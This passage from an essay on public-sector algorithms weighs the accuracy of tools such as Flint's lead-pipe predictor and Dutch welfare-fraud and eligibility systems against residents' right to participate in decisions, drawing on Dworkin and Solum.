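According to Huq, Flint's hit rate, the share of excavations that find a defective pipe, was "far lower" after the city gave up its pipe-finding tool. As an invented example, suppose a city can dig at 1,000 homes a year, and finds defective pipes at 70% of the homes the tool picks but 20% of the homes residents pick. Following the residents would leave 500 more defective pipes in the ground at the end of the year.

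If accuracy is all that matters, dropping the tool was a bad decision. If accuracy and participation are weighed on a single scale, it was probably still a bad decision, unless residents' control over the programme was worth a great deal. If 5,000 people had helped to make the decision in this invented city, the city would have given up one pipe replacement for every ten of them.

Residents can reasonably care about things that the hit rate doesn't measure. A city that checks every home on a street will have a lower hit rate than one that digs only where it expects to find a bad pipe, but it can tell every family on that street whether their pipe is safe. Parents may not be reassured if the tool gives their home a 10% chance of having a lead pipe.

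A dispute like this is partly about what the programme is for. The tool can help a city remove bad pipes quickly, but it can't determine whether speed matters more than giving every family an answer. Residents should have a say in that. If they want every home checked eventually, the city can still use the tool to decide which to check first.

Dworkin's distinction between policies and rights supports this compromise. Dworkin thinks officials can decide how much of a hearing to hold about a highway's route, because nobody normally has a right to stop the highway. The order in which a city digs up its streets seems like a similar question. But he makes an exception for projects that seriously threaten someone's life or health, and a lead pipe may do that. A family with a dangerous pipe might therefore have a right to a reasonably accurate search, even if most of their neighbours would prefer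 another method.

Someone who ranks participation above accuracy can still support keeping the tool, because Solum's principle gives people a right to present evidence and arguments but doesn't guarantee that they will win. A city could listen carefully to residents, explain why the tool finds more bad pipes, and keep using it.

#### Welfare tools in the Netherlands

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for detecting welfare fraud, and representatives of welfare recipients objected. Their position differed from that of Flint's residents, who benefit if a pipe-finding tool works. The savings from a fraud model go mostly to the public, while only welfare recipients risk being wrongly flagged.

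Dworkin thinks a majority can fairly decide how accurate a legal procedure should be if everyone faces roughly the same risk from its mistakes. This argument is weaker when the risk falls mostly on one group. Welfare recipients therefore have a good claim to more influence over a fraud-detection model than their share of the vote would give them.

It is harder to say how much influence objectors should have. Suppose a model would wrongly flag fewer people than caseworkers do, but some people object to it. An official who cared only about accuracy would use the model and listen to the objectors only in case they had noticed an error. If accuracy and participation were weighed on a single scale, the objection would count for something, but a large enough improvement in accuracy would outweigh it. If participation had a guaranteed minimum, the city would have to consult the objectors early enough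 to change the design, and answer them if it went ahead.

A stricter right might include a veto, though that goes well beyond what Solum defends. Using the veto in this example would lead caseworkers to wrongly suspect more recipients. Recipients might accept this if their real objection was to being treated as suspects for claiming a benefit, since a fairer model would still treat them that way. But their representatives would need to know whether they agreed, because someone facing an unnecessary investigation might prefer whichever method made fewer mistakes.

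Participation can also help an agency find faults, in which case there may be little to trade off. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed Dutch city that uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the legislation, and the city describes it in a public register of algorithms. The researchers worked with eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices, who mapped how the tool fits into the wider process.

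The participants helped the researchers identify hazards that they couldn't have seen from the register alone. These included people being denied eligibility, the system's performance getting worse, and people being unable to contest wrong decisions. Workshops like these are far cheaper than hearing thousands of appeals, and fixing one hazard could help every claimant.

de Troya and colleagues identified possible hazards, which is different from showing that the city made fewer errors afterwards. The study also relied on people who represent or assist the public, instead of recruiting welfare recipients themselves. An ombudsman who has handled many complaints may notice a pattern that no single recipient could, but may also miss problems that people never complain about.

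### How the case changes the answer

The four approaches often lead to the same remedy. The table shows roughly which remedy each approach supports in four situations. In the table, a "strict right" means the more demanding version of a right to participate.

| Situation | Accuracy alone | Single scale | Guaranteed minimum | Strict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged wages in thousands of claims | Repair | Repair, unless hearings are worth a lot | Repair, plus a written chance to correct the wages | Hearings first, then repair with any money left |
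| Someone else's conviction in one file | Appeal | Appeal | Appeal | Appeal |
| A fraud finding that depends on intent | Whichever method judges intent best | Probably a hearing | A hearing before the finding | A hearing before the finding |
| The order in which a city checks its pipes | The tool | Probably the tool | Consultation, then the tool | Consultation, and perhaps a veto |

Accuracy and participation both favor human review in the conviction case, because the person affected has the fact that the tool needs. They conflict most in the case of averaged wages, because one repair can correct thousands of claims that would otherwise need separate hearings. In the earlier example, appeals would be the better remedy on accuracy alone if the repair prevented fewer than 41 errors. Anyone comparing the remedies should therefore find out what kind of flaw the tool has before arguing about the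 value of being heard.

Higher stakes don't automatically favour either remedy. If wrongful denials become ten times as harmful and the value of a hearing stays the same, the case for repair gets stronger. But many people think someone facing prison is owed a fuller hearing than someone facing a small fine. If the value of a hearing also increases tenfold, the exchange rate doesn't change. If a minimum level of participation is guaranteed, higher stakes can raise that minimum. A letter might be enough before an agency recovers $50, while someone about to lose their only income might need to speak to an official first. Powell made a similar distinction between disability benefits and welfare, whose recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

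The balance also depends on how the law is worded. A hearing about a fixed income limit is mostly about facts, but if the law requires "reasonable" efforts to find work, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether someone's efforts were reasonable. Solum points out that general rules are always incomplete, and that legal procedures help settle what they mean in particular cases.

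It is hard to choose a remedy by accuracy alone when a rule depends on a word like "reasonable", because someone must decide what the word means before anyone can count the errors. An agency might test its tool against past officials' decisions. If those officials never considered how hard it is to look for work while caring for a sick parent, the tool could match their decisions perfectly and repeat their mistake. A claimant who raises the point at a hearing would be challenging the standard the agency used to measure accuracy.
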